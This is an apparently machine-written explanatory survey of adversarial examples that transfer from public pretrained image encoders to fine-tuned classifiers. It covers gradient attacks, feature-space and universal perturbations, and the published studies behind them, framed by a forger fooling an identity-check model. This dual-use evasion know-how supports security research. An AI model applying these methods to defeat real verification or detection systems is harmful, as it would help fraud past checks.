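# Does the transfer of adversarial attacks between pretrained and fine-tuned models count as an attack?

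## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. An example made for one model often works on others too, which researchers call transferability. This matters in practice when many models are derived from one public model, because anyone can download the public model and take as long as they need to develop adversarial examples on it. Some security practitioners record transferability as a type of attack, while others record it as a model property that attackers exploit.

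Suppose a firm that checks identity documents downloads a public image model and trains it further on its own scans of passports and driving licences, to make a private model that sorts uploads into genuine and forged. A stranger who has never sent anything to the firm's system downloads the same public model. Working only on that copy, the stranger alters a scan of a forged licence by amounts too small to notice, then uploads it, and the firm's model accepts it as genuine. The firm keeps a risk register, a list of what can go wrong and who has to deal with it. It could record this case as an attack by the stranger, a weakness in its own model or a flaw that came with the public one, and each entry would assign the work to different people.

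The firm is invented, but researchers study nearly the same situation. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can download the same public model as the user but has no access to the user's task. Wang, Yao and colleagues carried out an early attack of this kind in *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, against a face recognition model they had built from a public one. They drew 1,000 random pairs of photographs of different celebrities and altered the first photograph in each pair without querying the model under attack. The model identified the altered photograph as the person in the second photograph in 92.6% of the pairs.

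Actual fraud appears to use cruder methods. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, report that the identity verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring. The calculated alterations that Vassilev and colleagues describe come from researchers testing systems, so the opening case rests much more on laboratory evidence than on recorded crime.

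### Base models and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a developer trains a model on a very large collection of data with no single use in mind. Pretraining on images often requires no labels. Contrastive learning, for instance, trains a model to give similar images similar representations and dissimilar images different ones. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A base model is a pretrained model that other people reuse as a starting point, and fine-tuning means training all or part of it further for a new task. A model's lineage is the chain of models from which it descends.

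An encoder alone cannot sort documents. The firm has to add a head, one or a few layers that turn features into a decision. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) defines the combination, in slightly different notation, as

h(x) = f(g(x; θ); φ)

where g is the encoder with its weights θ, and f is the head with its weights φ. The variants of fine-tuning differ in which of these weights change.

With a frozen encoder, training changes only the head and leaves θ as downloaded. Wang and colleagues copied all but the last layer of VGG-Face, a public network that distinguishes 2,622 people, added one new layer, and trained that layer to recognise 65 celebrities. The resulting model was 98.55% accurate, whereas the same architecture trained from random weights reached 42.31%. The drawback is that very little of the finished model is private. ResNet-50, a common image encoder, has roughly 23 million weights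 and produces 2,048 features per image. A single-layer head that uses those features to classify images as genuine or forged adds 4,098 weights, and only those are private to the firm.

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's values and can change every weight, both θ and φ. This takes more computation and leaves the stranger with a less exact copy of the model the firm runs.

Small adapters are an intermediate case. The best known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A share an inner dimension of 8, the firm trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Adapters can also come separately from the base model, so a lineage can include several suppliers. *3. Development-time threats*, part of the Open Worldwide Application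 Security Project (OWASP) guide to AI security, lists LoRA modules among the forms in which a supplier may deliver a model.

According to *Secure Transfer Learning*, people who fine-tune image classifiers mostly train the head and either freeze the encoder or adjust it slightly. A threat model should specify which parts of the model were fine-tuned, and how much. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial images prepared on other models from the same base worked far better against models with only a new head than against fully fine-tuned ones.

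### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Let f now stand for a whole classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. Following the definition in *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), an adversarial example is an altered image x* that satisfies two conditions:

f(x*) ≠ y and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The second condition sets the perturbation budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Many experiments measure the change with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8 within that range. All 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 pixel image may change at once.

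The budget is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Wang and colleagues preferred a measure of structural difference called DSSIM, which tracks human perception more closely, and set its limit at 0.003. Success rates from studies with different budgets are not directly comparable. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) points out that robustness figures can shift considerably when a tester changes the limit. In the identity case, the usual budgets may even be too strict, because a forger gains little from making a change invisible if no clerk looks at the uploads.

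For someone who holds a model's weights, finding the alteration is routine. The fast gradient sign method works out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error J, and then moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent instead takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any value that exceeds the budget back to its limit. Either method can be used for an untargeted attack, meant to cause any wrong answer, or a targeted attack, meant to cause a particular one. With two classes, as in the firm's system, the two kinds of attack are equivalent.

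The stranger has a difficulty here. The firm's head is private, so there is no J to increase. The public encoder offers something else to aim at. In the method of Lei and colleagues, the attacker picks a target image xₜ (in the identity case, a scan of a genuine licence) and looks for an alteration δ such that

‖E(xₜ) − E(x + δ)‖₂ ≤ η, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where E is the public encoder, η is a small number and p marks the choice of norm. If the firm has kept E frozen, its head now receives nearly the same features for the forged licence as for the genuine one, and has almost nothing left by which to tell them apart. If the firm has retrained the encoder, the guarantee goes, though the image may still work.

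### What the attacker knows

Security researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target. In the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. OWASP's *2. Input threats* calls these perfect-, zero- and partial-knowledge evasion. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but testers assume it to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

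An attacker without the weights can use trial and error, sending variations of an image and observing the model's answers. Some methods need the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while Arakelyan and colleagues cite budgets of 1,000 to 100,000. The firm can notice a run of near-identical licences from one account, and a limit on queries slows the search.

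The other route is to prepare adversarial examples on a surrogate model and then use them against the target. The surrogate might be another supplier's product for a similar task, a model that the attacker trained, or a stolen copy. The attacker searches for the examples entirely on their own machine, so OWASP lists zero queries to the target. The stranger in the opening case does not need to build or steal a surrogate, because the firm's own base model is publicly available.

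Adversarial examples can transfer even between models with no shared lineage. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images that fooled closed production models after being prepared on several public CLIP models, which developers train to match pictures with captions. A known base model gives the attacker an unusually well-matched surrogate for the target model.

The stranger's level of knowledge is hard to label. The stranger knows every weight of the original encoder but nothing about the head, the training scans or the system's answers. Arakelyan and colleagues call this grey-box, and in their experiments a grey-box attacker knows at least the base model's weights. OWASP describes surrogates as a method for attackers with zero knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024) lists "transfer attacks" as a third category alongside white-box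 and black-box attacks, which confuses what an attacker knows with how the attacker proceeds. A threat model is clearer if it states which weights are public, whether outsiders can query the system, and whether they can find out which base model it came from. The opening case assumes they can identify the base model. Wang and colleagues left open whether an attacker could identify an unknown base model by querying the model built on it.

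### Three uses of the word "transfer"

Much of the disagreement arises because "transfer" is used in three ways. Transferability is the observed tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to work on another, whether or not anyone exploits it. Transfer-based evasion is the act of fooling a target model with inputs prepared on a surrogate. A transfer learning attack, as OWASP uses the term, is tampering with a base model so that the models others train from it misbehave.

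Transfer is a statistical regularity. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measures it as the share of adversarial examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. If 800 altered scans fool the public model and 600 of those also fool the firm's, the transfer rate is 75%. That rate describes the batch and is little help in predicting the result for any single scan. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will work on an unseen target. This constrains a forger who can risk only one rejected upload.

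Discussions of the subject often mix the three. Wang and colleagues present their method as an attack that exploits transfer learning, so a reader could easily classify it as a transfer learning attack, even though nobody had tampered with the base model. OWASP clearly separates backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a chosen trigger, from other kinds of evasion, which exploit weaknesses that arise naturally in training. The stranger used a natural weakness, and it affects far more than one firm. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which tests the same kind of attack on models that process recordings of brain activity, calls it a shared upstream risk, because one public encoder may support many separately adapted systems.

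Someone who objects that "this is a property, not an attack" is usually talking about transferability, and someone who replies that a forged licence got through is talking about evasion. Both can be right. Confusing either with tampering is more harmful because it leads the firm to run the wrong check. Suppose the register lists a "transfer learning attack", so the firm compares the checksum of its downloaded base model with the one the supplier published. The two match because the file is genuine, but the forged licence still gets through.

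## Why an input that fools a base model often fools its fine-tuned versions

A genuine base model can still pass on a weakness, because ordinary training produces weaknesses, and these tend to be similar across models. Researchers first noticed this in networks that shared no weights. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained from scratch with different settings or on a separate set of images. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples come from overfitting, in which a model memorises quirks of its own training data, because models trained on different data should have different quirks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) added that when several networks misclassify the same altered image, they often give the same wrong answer.

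### From a surprise to a method

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models as a method of attack. They defined transferability as a property of adversarial examples but also called it a threat vector, so both sides of the disagreement over whether transfer counts as an attack can cite them.

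They first measured how widely adversarial examples transfer. They took five separate sets of 10,000 images from a standard collection of handwritten digits and trained five kinds of model on each set, including neural networks, decision trees and logistic regression. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of the adversarial examples made on one another, and neural networks at least 49%. Results varied much more between different kinds of model. A decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on the kind of model they came from, while a neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The alterations were large. In tests between neural networks, the researchers let each pixel change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times a limit of 8/255.

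Papernot and colleagues then attacked two commercial classifiers, hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each one 800 queries, trained a surrogate on the returned labels, and used it to craft adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data relies partly on luck, while one who trains it to imitate the target can raise the transfer rate with more work.

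### Why unrelated models make the same mistakes

One well-supported explanation concerns what models learn from their data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

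It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst alteration δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. In the licence case, it might be a faint regularity in the grain of genuine scans, which a forger can imitate with tiny changes. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model uses any feature that helps, robust or not, and two models trained for similar tasks are likely to learn many of the same features.

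Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering each training image until an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then relabelling it as that class, so that every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained information about the wrong class that also holds for real images. The researchers then trained five architectures on images altered the same way using a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary models of that architecture. The explanation predicts this result, though five architectures are a small sample.

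Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from those. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also questions how separate robust and non-robust features are, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much a transferred example raises the target's error. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the error ℓ grows as each input value increases. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves the input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's error changes roughly linearly over that distance, it rises by

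Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos α

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and α is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with the target's own weights would get the full ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.5 gives half of that, and one with a cosine of 0 gives nothing. The attacker can improve the angle by choosing a better surrogate, but the size of the gradient depends only on the target. In experiments with handwritten digits and Android malware, surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced more damaging examples. Simple surrogates also tended to work better than complicated ones, because their error depends less on which training images they happened to see.

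Other researchers start from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a model switches from one answer to another. Demontis and colleagues cite several earlier papers suggesting that different models learn intersecting boundaries, so a change that pushes an input across one model's boundary often pushes it across another's. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that this happens because networks trained on the same data all resemble the same simple linear classifier. That account came from work on small images, and Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, note that a later study found it did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The broader explanations are reasonably compatible, since models that use the same fragile features will tend to have gradients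 that point the same way and boundaries that lie close together in those directions.

Klause and Bunzel found no consistent correlation between the similarity of two image networks and the success of attacks transferred between them. They compared 20 networks using centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks match in which images they represent as similar. SqueezeNet, for instance, was most similar to MNASNet, yet black-box attacks transferred between them at one of the lowest rates. A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network predicted the success rates of targeted black-box attacks to within one percentage point in 96% of cases, but it was that accurate in under 4% of cases for white-box attacks as a group. The tree may simply have learned from the layer counts which networks are easy to attack. All the similarity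 scores fell between 0.32 and 0.57, and the study included no base model paired with its own fine-tuned version, so it is a poor guide to transfer between closely related models.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, came closer to testing lineage. They trained 60 detectors, covering six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. They altered fake images to fool each detector, within a budget of 8/255, and tried them on all the others, counting only fakes that the target had caught before the alteration. They then compared pairs of detectors that were otherwise alike. Shared pretraining raised the success rate by 21.25 percentage points under a Carlini-Wagner attack that they designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Under AutoAttack, a standard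 set of attacks, shared architecture had the largest effect, at 22.34 points. Detectors with different architectures cannot start from the same downloaded weights, so some of the pretraining effect must come from similar training rather than shared weights.

### What a shared encoder adds

An attacker who has the target's actual encoder can do more than hope that two models learned similar features. Suppose the firm has frozen the encoder g and added the simplest kind of head, a list of weights w and a constant b. The model gives each upload a score

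s(x) = w · g(x) + b

and rejects it as forged if the score is positive. When the stranger alters the upload by δ, the score changes by

s(x + δ) − s(x) = w · d, where d = g(x + δ) − g(x)

Altering an input changes a linear head's score by w · d, where w is the head's weights and d is the change in the encoder's output; the head's constant term cancels out. Someone who does not know w can still compute d exactly from the public encoder, and d is the same for every firm that has frozen that encoder. One alteration therefore changes the score of every head whose weights have a component along d.

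Whether the attack transfers depends on the head, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the forged licence scores 1.2 and is accepted only if its score falls below 0, so its margin is 1.2. The alteration shifts the encoder's output by 2.0 in the direction −u. Let u and the head's weight vector w both have length 1, and call w · u the overlap. If the overlap is 0.8, the score drops by 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 to −0.4, and the head accepts the forged licence. If another firm's head has the same margin but an overlap of 0.3, the score drops by only 0.6, and that head still rejects the licence.

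A shift in an arbitrary direction would hardly change either firm's score. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the average absolute overlap between a fixed direction and a random one as about √(2/πH), where H is the number of features. This is 0.018 for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, so a shift of 2.0 would typically change the score by less than 0.04. The attacker therefore needs a direction that matters to the task. The method of Lei and colleagues finds one by moving the features towards those of a genuine licence, since any head that accepts the genuine licence and rejects the forged one must respond to the difference between them.

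Gupta and colleagues also show why a different encoder would not serve the same purpose. They consider two networks that give identical outputs for every image but represent images differently. A matrix Q relates the two sets of features, and the second network's head compensates for the difference. An altered image has the same effect on both networks. If someone instead adds a perturbation directly to the features, it does the same harm in both only if

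wᵀQ = w

which a random rotation almost never satisfies. In a related experiment, the researchers trained ten networks that had the same architecture and differed only in their random seed. Altered images transferred between them, but perturbations of their internal features mostly did not. Knowing a target's architecture is therefore not enough to know what its features mean. With a frozen copy of the same encoder, Q is the identity matrix and the condition always holds.

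Fine-tuning the encoder weakens this link but may not break it. Suppose in the example that fine-tuning changes the shift from −2.0u to −2.0u + r, where r has length at most 0.5, and that the head and the margin stay the same. Because w has length 1, r can change the score by at most 0.5 in either direction. For the head with an overlap of 0.8, the score now falls by between 1.1 and 2.1. The smallest possible drop is below the margin of 1.2, so the forged licence may still get through but is no longer certain to. It would be certain only if r were shorter than 0.4. For the head with an overlap of 0.3, the score falls by at most 1.1, so that head is still safe. In practice, fine-tuning also changes the head and the features of the unaltered scan, so the margin changes too, by an amount the stranger cannot see.

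### How much weakness a fine-tuned model inherits

Zhang, Sang and colleagues measured this kind of inheritance in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (2021; AAAI 2023). They trained a ResNet-18 on each of seven image datasets in three ways: from scratch, by adding a new head to a frozen ImageNet model, and by fully fine-tuning the ImageNet model. They then attacked every model directly, using ten steps of projected gradient descent with ε = 0.5. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy on the original images, then on the altered ones.

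| Image collection | From scratch | New head only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 / 40.23 | 86.45 / 3.38 | 89.78 / 15.70 |
| NICO (objects in varied settings) | 81.29 / 53.45 | 91.03 / 10.34 | 94.27 / 28.33 |
| Flowers | 61.29 / 55.96 | 87.98 / 8.23 | 91.98 / 27.86 |
| Cars | 74.54 / 53.61 | 41.90 / 0.12 | 81.25 / 18.57 |
| Food | 74.52 / 28.24 | 58.59 / 0.74 | 78.93 / 22.30 |
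| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 / 57.33 | 78.48 / 0.00 | 95.54 / 1.34 |
| Alphabet (noisy letters) | 100.00 / 99.92 | 59.60 / 0.00 | 99.94 / 2.90 |

Full fine-tuning gave the best accuracy on original images for every dataset except Alphabet, but the models trained from scratch withstood the attack better on every dataset. The contrast was starkest on CIFAR-10, where pretraining barely improved accuracy on original images, yet accuracy under attack was 1.34% for the fine-tuned model and 57.33% for the model trained from scratch. The pattern mostly held when Zhang and colleagues varied the attack and its budget, although in 28 further comparisons the fine-tuned model did slightly better in one and clearly better in another.

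The table shows that pretrained models are weaker, but not that the weakness came from the base model, since the researchers made each attack on the model they were testing. In another experiment, they used only the ImageNet model to compute universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model when added to almost any image. These patterns clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models on images from the new tasks, but barely affected the models trained from scratch. On the Alphabet collection, a pattern made for the finished fine-tuned model already worked at the start of fine-tuning, before the model could have learned much from the letters. These results are good evidence that the fragile features came from the base model.

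The loss of robustness was generally greater when the new images differed more from ImageNet, which is discouraging for a firm that works with scanned documents. Larger base models did somewhat better. Averaged over the seven collections, the attack removed 81.47% of a fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy and 69.12% of the largest network's. Robustness can also carry over to fine-tuned models. When Zhang and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to a base model that had undergone adversarial training (training on altered images), accuracy under attack on Pets rose from 15.70% to 75.44%.

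Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved limits on how far a linear head's robustness can fall for a given encoder. For one image with correct class y, no alteration within the budget can change the answer if every such alteration satisfies

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of |f(x)_y − f(x)_j| / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

Here f(x)_j is the score for class j, and W_j is the list of head weights that produces it. The right-hand side is the margin divided by the length of the relevant weights. In the licence example it equals 1.2, so an alteration that moves the features by less than 1.2 cannot get the forgery accepted, however the attacker prepared it. The stranger's shift of 2.0 exceeds that limit, but this does not guarantee that the attack works, as the head with an overlap of 0.3 shows.

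A companion theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average error. Apart from a term for sampling error, the rise is at most a constant times the size of the head's weights times the average, across images, of the largest shift an attacker can cause in the features. Nern and colleagues tested this with adversarially trained encoders. With an ImageNet encoder, the average largest shift was 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 2.75 on a set of ordinary photographs. The error rose by 9.4 on the clothing and 0.14 on the photographs. The bound is loose, at least twelve times the observed rise in all six of their main tests. A firm could measure the shift without labels and use it to compare candidate base models, but could not calculate a transfer rate from it.

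### When transfer should fail

Transfer should become less reliable the more fine-tuning changes the encoder. Consistent with this, Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks worked far better on models with only a new head. Transfer should also fail when the head's output depends little on the direction in which the features moved. If another firm uses the same encoder to tell passports from driving licences, an alteration that makes a forged licence look genuine may not change that model's answers. Neither kind of failure means the model is robust. Zhang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model was almost defenceless against an attacker who had its weights, whether or not examples from the base model still worked on it.

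Transfer also depends on how the attacker prepares the example. Demontis and colleagues distinguish examples that only just cross the surrogate's decision boundary from those that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. High-confidence examples transfer better, because a small difference between the models is enough to put a borderline example back on the correct side, but they require a larger change to the image.

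If models share weaknesses because they rely on the same fragile features, adversarial examples from an ordinary model should work poorly on one whose training discouraged those features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports this pattern for projected gradient descent attacks, which transferred weakly between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers but more strongly among adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 adversarially trained models, found that such models make better surrogates for preparing attacks than ordinary ones do. A supplier who hardens a public base model may therefore make its fine-tuned versions harder to fool while giving attackers a better surrogate.

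Attackers without the right base model do worse on average, as expected. In Mamede and colleagues' experiments, examples from a randomly chosen other detector succeeded 7.21% of the time under AutoAttack and 19.52% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The success rate rose to 64.48% when the researchers used the most effective example for each image, chosen across both attacks and all surrogates except those with the target's architecture or its complete set of fake training images. A real attacker could not know in advance which example would work best, so this is an upper limit for that group of surrogates, but an attacker who can make repeated attempts could get closer to it than the averages suggest.

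## Attacking a fine-tuned image model through its public base model

Since 2020, researchers have designed several attacks, mostly on image classifiers, that use the target's public base model as the surrogate. Reported success rates have risen, but they depend heavily on the base model and on how its user fine-tuned it.

### What the attacker knows and needs

As in the opening case, the attacker knows the base model's weights but not the head, its labels, the fine-tuning data or how much of the encoder the owner retrained. In *Headless Horseman* (2020), the attacker also doesn't know how many classes the target has and never sees its outputs.

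The stranger chooses a goal that depends only on the encoder's output, then searches for a change to the image that achieves it within the budget. The stranger contacts the firm's system only to upload the finished image.

Papers differ on what they assume the attacker has besides the base model. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) lets the attacker use images from the base model's pretraining set. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows neither the pretraining data nor the target's task and has only some other collection of images. In both, the attacker looks for a universal perturbation. In *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the attacker instead alters each image separately, which fits the identity case better because the stranger already holds the forged scan. The basic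 assumptions have changed little. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes an attacker who works from a public encoder and tries to make any model built on it give wrong answers, even after fine-tuning.

These attacks can transfer in two ways. In incidental transfer, the attacker makes an ordinary adversarial example to fool the surrogate, and it happens to fool the target too. In optimised transfer, the attacker chooses an objective because its effect should survive the target's unknown head or retrained weights. The resulting example may be worse at fooling the surrogate than an ordinary one.

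In the success rates below, Ban and Dong, and Zheng and colleagues, count every wrong answer on the altered test images as a success, even if the model would have misclassified the original image. A ten-class model guessing at random would be wrong about 90% of the time, so a success rate near 90% on such a task means the attack has destroyed nearly all the useful information.

### Reusing ordinary adversarial examples

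Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested incidental transfer. They trained a model on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on a smaller collection with the same labels. They then used the fast gradient sign method on the pretrained model to alter test images for the fine-tuned model, without querying the fine-tuned model.

In one experiment, the first model learned handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and the second learned digits from USPS, a postal collection. The researchers trained the second model in three ways and measured its accuracy on altered images, counting only those it had classified correctly before the alteration. Its accuracy was 17.53% when it was fine-tuned from the first model, 70.59% when both models had started from a third model trained on photographs of house numbers, and above 80% when it had started from random weights.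 The budget for altering the images was 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Transfer was clearly much stronger when the second model was fine-tuned directly from the first, but the fine-tuning set contained only 74 images, which left little room for the two models to diverge. The method also requires both models to have the same labels. A general-purpose base model has no "genuine" and "forged" classes, so the stranger would first have to fine-tune a copy on licence scans. The surrogate and the firm's model would then both be fine-tuned from the same base model, which is closer to the experiment with the 70.59% result.

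To compare transferred examples with direct attacks, the researchers defined

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

where a_b is the target's accuracy on examples from the surrogate and a_w its accuracy on examples made with its own weights. A lower γ means better transfer. For the fine-tuned USPS model γ fell below zero, so examples from its source model did more damage than examples made on the model itself. However, the fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and an attacker with full knowledge could use a stronger method.

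In the table by Zhang, Sang and colleagues in the previous section, fine-tuned models were less robust to direct attacks than models trained from scratch. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports the opposite for MNIST. Under direct attack, a model fine-tuned on 600 images had 84.96% accuracy, compared with 50.86% for a model trained from scratch on 600 images. Both results may be right, since a model trained from scratch on so few images is a weak comparison and a one-step attack is a mild test. The experiments still show that a fine-tuned model can be more robust to direct attacks and also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made on its source model.

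### Attacking without the head

*Headless Horseman* first tested whether an attacker needs a head at all. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and used one to attack another. In place of the surrogate's head, they used the distance from an image's features to the average features of each class:

d_y(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_y‖

where f is the encoder and μ_y is the average for class y. The attack moved each image away from its own class average and towards the others. At a budget of 8/255, this left the target with 10.57% accuracy, compared with 11.01% for projected gradient descent using the surrogate's head. Features alone were enough, although this attacker knew the target's training data and classes.

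A second, label-blind attack dropped that assumption. The target had a frozen ImageNet encoder and a new layer trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker used the original ImageNet head to rank its 1,000 classes for an image, chose one of the highly ranked classes, and altered the image to look more like that class. Even if the class has nothing to do with the target's task, this also changes features that the new layer uses. The attack worked best with classes that already had a high predicted probability.

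The attack raised the target's error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the encoder. Few later papers report this comparison, though it matters for any classifier that already often misclassifies slightly noisy images.

### Designing perturbations to survive fine-tuning

Ban and Dong compared the weights of three public base models before and after fine-tuning and found that the later layers changed most. They therefore aimed their attack at the earliest layers, which detect edges and textures. Their basic method looks for one pattern δ that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible across many images:

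maximise over δ: E[‖f₁(x + δ)‖²], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05

where f₁(x) is the first layer's output. The excess activity hides the details that later layers need. A refined version adds random noise images with varied brightness and contrast to the search, so that the pattern does not depend too closely on ImageNet.

Across ten new tasks, the refined attack succeeded on average 72.20% of the time on models fine-tuned from a ResNet-101, 77.80% for a ResNet-50 and 95.30% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Success rates varied widely between tasks. For the ResNet-101, the rate was 94.99% on pet breeds but 11.40% on house numbers.

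Ban and Dong also compared incidental and optimised transfer on the ResNet-101. An ordinary universal perturbation, made to push images across the base model's decision boundaries, fooled the base model on 88.14% of ImageNet images but averaged 43.86% on the fine-tuned models. Their basic first-layer attack fooled the base model on 37.44% of ImageNet images but averaged 66.95% on the fine-tuned models. A tester who chose the perturbation that worked best on the base model would therefore have underestimated the risk to the models built from it.

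They argue that a pattern carries over when different images require similar changes. They measured this similarity by the average cosine between the gradients for successive images, which was 0.6125 for their attack and 0.0018 for the ordinary perturbation. But the attack with the lowest value, 0.0008, had the second-highest success rate after fine-tuning, at 59.39%, so gradient alignment does not fully explain why the first-layer attack works.

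Zhou and colleagues trained a network, the generator G, to produce the pattern by minimising

L = α · L_adv + β · L_hfc + λ · L_q

The first term pushes the features of altered images away from those of the originals. The second changes fine texture, which strongly influences how networks classify images. The third keeps the alteration small. The attack, called AdvEncoder, can produce either a faint pattern over the whole image, with a budget of 10/255, or a visible patch covering 3% of it.

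The researchers tested 14 pretraining methods, four target tasks and two sets of attacker images. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the average success rate ranged from 66.88% to 83.02% for the faint pattern and from 91.39% to 94.67% for the patch, depending on the pretraining method. A forger could use a patch only if nobody looks at the upload, or if the patch could pass for a stain or a sticker.

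They also tested earlier attacks on six ImageNet encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the attacker's images and STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, as the target task. AdvEncoder's faint pattern averaged 56.3%, the ordinary universal perturbation 45.8%, and the best version of Ban and Dong's attack 42.3%. An attack designed to survive fine-tuning can lose its advantage over an ordinary one on other encoders, or when the attacker lacks the pretraining images.

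Zheng and colleagues found a likely reason: different base models are weak at different depths. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. Their attack lowers the average cosine similarity between the original and altered tokens at layer k:

S_k(x, x′) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ cos(f_k(x)ₜ, f_k(x′)ₜ)

where T is the set of tokens. Lower similarity on the base model went with higher success on the fine-tuned one, so the attacker can judge an example without querying the target. The attack tries the first layer, and if the similarity stays above 0.25, it attacks the middle and late layers together, selects the four with the lowest similarity, and attacks those again.

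The weakest layers were the earliest in transformers pretrained with MAE, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of images. They were in the middle for DINO, which trains a network to match another version of itself, and at the end for AugReg, which uses labelled images. An attack on the first layer should therefore work well only against MAE. The results bear this out, as the average success rates on ten tasks after full fine-tuning show:

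| Attack | AugReg | MAE | DINO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong's universal perturbation | 34.39% | 94.74% | 23.02% | 50.72% |
| NRDM, an older feature attack | 93.60% | 71.41% | 82.47% | 82.49% |
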